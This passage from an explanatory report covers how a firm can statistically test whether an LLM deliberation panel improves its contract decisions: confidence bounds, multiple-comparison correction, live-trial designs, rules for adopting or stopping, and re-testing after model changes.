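This calculation assumes that, before seeing the results, the firm has no reason to expect irreversible commitments to differ from its other classes in a particular direction. That is doubtful if those commitments already get the best model and the fullest documents. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed spread. It becomes +0.6 with a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 3, and −4.3 with 10 points. A firm with three classes can hardly tell which spread is right, so pooling can't justify letting a panel make irreversible commitments alone.

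Finding no spoiled answers at all provides some reassurance. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the highest rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, after no events in *n* cases:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 cases, this limit is 0.99%, so the hurt rate is probably below 1%. For the twelve commitments the firm makes in a year, it is 22%. With $2 million at stake, even a 1% hurt rate would cost an average of $20,000 per contract. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, so 300 constructed contracts can't establish it for real ones.

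### Mistakes in comparing classes

Testing several classes increases the chance of a false positive. The Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) uses to compare prompts, limits this risk. With three classes, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant. To be safe, a firm that tests three classes should plan for about a third more cases in each, for example, 1,050 amended contracts instead of 780.

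*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models are fair, tests its main hypotheses only on whole categories. It reports subdivisions with intervals but no significance tests, and its software labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. A firm could similarly run significance tests on its two or three classes and only describe the results for smaller groups within them.

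Comparing significance across classes can mislead when the classes differ in size. A year of routine renewals gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 points, while a year of amended contracts gives it the same chance only for an effect of 4.2 points. If the result is significant for renewals but not for amended contracts, the only reason may be that there were more renewals. Uneven variation can mislead in the same way. In the forecasting trial by Schneider and Schramm, two improvements were nearly equal, but only the smaller was significant.

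Testing directly whether the effect differs between classes avoids this problem. However, with two classes of equal size, detecting a 3-point difference in effect takes four times as many contracts in total as detecting a 3-point average effect across both.

Repeated runs on one contract count as a single case, so the analyst should average them before calculating the standard error. If the trial tests several settings on each case, the bootstrap should resample whole cases. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) resamples its 304 queries this way because resampling individual results would understate the uncertainty.

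Groups chosen after seeing the results are the hardest to correct for, because nobody knows how many others the analyst would have considered. Hu and colleagues report that debate raised Llama's accuracy by 13 points over the vote on 90 questions requiring three facts, compared with 3.3 points on all 300 questions. The effect was smaller on questions requiring two or four facts, and the groups differed less for Ministral. There is no obvious reason why debate should help most when a question requires three facts, so chance is a likely explanation. A firm that finds such a group should define it in writing and test it on new cases.

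### Measuring the effect in live use

A trial on stored cases can't show how the panel performs on next month's contracts or how staff respond to it. Five designs can provide evidence from live use, each with its own assumptions.

| Design | What it assumes | If the decision changes what the firm can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Both methods receive the same file at the same time | The firm sees only the result of the existing method's choice, so experts must judge the disputed cases |
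| Random assignment | The method used on one case doesn't affect other cases | The firm can still compare average profits or losses |
| Random audit below the gate | The audited cases are a random sample of those the gate skipped | Experts must judge disputes unless the panel's answer takes effect |
| Comparison around a threshold | Nothing else changes at the threshold, and nobody moves cases across it | The firm can compare profits or losses, but only near the threshold |
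| Reweighting logged cases | The log records each case's chance of deliberation, and every relevant choice had some chance | The firm can compare profits or losses if the recorded choice took effect |

In silent running, the panel deliberates on live cases, but the existing method decides. This is the safest design, and it keeps the comparison paired. At $25 per contract, running the panel on 780 amended contracts would cost about $20,000. Because staff don't see the panel's answers, the firm won't learn whether they would have followed its advice or stopped checking it.

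Random assignment can show this. The software randomly chooses which method decides each contract, and the firm compares the results. The comparison is no longer paired, however, so the firm needs more contracts. If the two methods are right 85% and 88% of the time, it needs about 4,070 contracts, or ten years' worth, to detect the difference. It can reduce that number by running both methods on every contract and choosing at random only when they disagree, because matching decisions should lead to the same result. If staff see the panel's reasoning, though, they may learn from it and handle other contracts differently. In that case, the firm could assign whole teams or weeks to one method and treat the contracts in each team or week as a group of related cases.

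It makes little sense to choose at random on an irreversible $2 million commitment when a lawyer could examine the dispute.

A random audit of the cases that a gate skips, including unanimous ones, can also measure the net effect of deliberating on them. If the gate skips 9,000 renewals a year, a 5% audit covers 450 of them. At the disagreement rate in the example, that is enough to detect a net effect of about 2.8 points, but a smaller effect could go unnoticed.

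A firm that already has a fixed threshold can compare cases on either side of it. If contracts above $10,000 go to a panel, those worth $10,100 should otherwise resemble those worth $9,900, so a difference in their results is evidence of deliberation's effect near $10,000. The comparison fails if a manager also starts checking contracts at that amount, or if employees split contracts to stay below it. An unusually large number of contracts just under $10,000 would be a warning sign of splitting.

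Reweighting uses old records to estimate how a different gate would have performed. Suppose the gate deliberates whenever the model's confidence is below 70% and on a random 5% of other cases, and the firm is considering a threshold of 80%. Of 1,000 contracts with scores between 70% and 80%, 50 went to the panel, so each represents 20 contracts. The panel was right on 45 of the 50 (90%), and the existing method was right on 817 of the other 950 (86%). The higher threshold would have produced an estimated 40 more right decisions, but the standard error is 44, which is too large to tell whether it would have helped. If 20% of those contracts had gone to the panel, the standard error would have been about 24. Without random selection, the firm would have had no panel results to reweight.

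A decision can also change the outcome that a forecast is scored on. If a panel predicts a late delivery and the firm persuades the supplier to hurry, the delivery arrives on time and the forecast counts as wrong. More useful warnings can therefore make the panel look less accurate. The firm can avoid this by withholding forecasts from decision-makers during the test, or by ignoring a random share of warnings when a late delivery would do little harm. If it needs to act on every warning, it can randomly assign the forecasting method and compare total losses instead of accuracy.

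Managers who want to check live results every week can use statistical tests that allow repeated checks, but these tests need more data. On one large benchmark, Kotawala found that such a test required 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at the end.

### When to adopt, restrict or stop

The firm should base its decision on the saving per case after paying for the panel, separately for each class.

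| 95% confidence interval for the saving | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Adopt deliberation in that class |
| Includes zero, and mistakes are easy to reverse | Keep the existing method and run the panel silently until a date fixed in advance |
| Includes zero, and mistakes are hard to reverse | Keep the existing method, but send disagreements to an expert |
| Entirely below zero | Stop deliberating in that class |
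| Above zero in one predefined part of the class, and significantly higher there than in the rest | Restrict deliberation to that part |

Waiting for the interval to exclude zero can be expensive. If deliberation saves $230,000 a year on amended contracts, a two-year trial in which the firm keeps following the existing method costs it $460,000 in lost savings. The firm could therefore state in its plan that it will adopt deliberation provisionally on weaker evidence. The published comparisons with a vote suggest starting with an expected effect of zero and a standard deviation of perhaps 2 points. After a year with 24 corrections and 12 spoiled decisions, the estimate would then be +1.9 points, worth about $385 per contract, while deliberation costs $25 per contract. There would be about a 7% chance that deliberation costs more than it saves. That risk seems reasonable when the firm can easily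 switch back, but not for commitments it can't undo.

After adopting the panel, the firm should keep running the existing method in the background, since one extra call costs very little and the firm would otherwise have nothing to compare the panel with. The firm could end deliberation on amended contracts if the panel spoils at least eight of the next twelve disputed ones. This rule would end deliberation 2% of the time if the panel still corrects twice as many decisions as it spoils, and 63% of the time if the ratio has reversed. A single very large loss also justifies a pause while someone reads the transcript.

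A new model can alter the help and hurt rates and call for a new test, and so can changes to the gate, the prompts, the token limits or the documents supplied. A quick check is to run both methods on 500 stored cases and count how often their decisions differ. If they used to differ on 9% of cases, a count outside roughly 32 to 58 suggests that something has changed. A count within that range doesn't show that the new version works as well as the old one, because the methods could differ just as often while the panel now makes decisions worse instead of correcting them.

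Failing to find a difference between an old and a new version doesn't prove that they perform equally well. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of cases needed to show that two versions are within a chosen margin of each other. If they differ on 9% of cases and the margin is 2 points, the formula gives about 1,390 cases for an 80% chance of showing this. But when the versions are equally accurate, 1,390 cases give only a 60% chance, because the estimated difference can be too high or too low. An 80% chance then requires about 1,930 cases.

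Measuring the new net effect directly is usually more useful. A firm that has kept its 780 amended contracts from the first trial, with the right answers, can run the updated methods on all of them in a day or so instead of waiting two years. It should add new contracts regularly and avoid tuning prompts on the stored ones, or the results will gradually become too optimistic. If only the price of the models changes, the firm can recalculate the break-even point without a new trial, because price affects only *c*.
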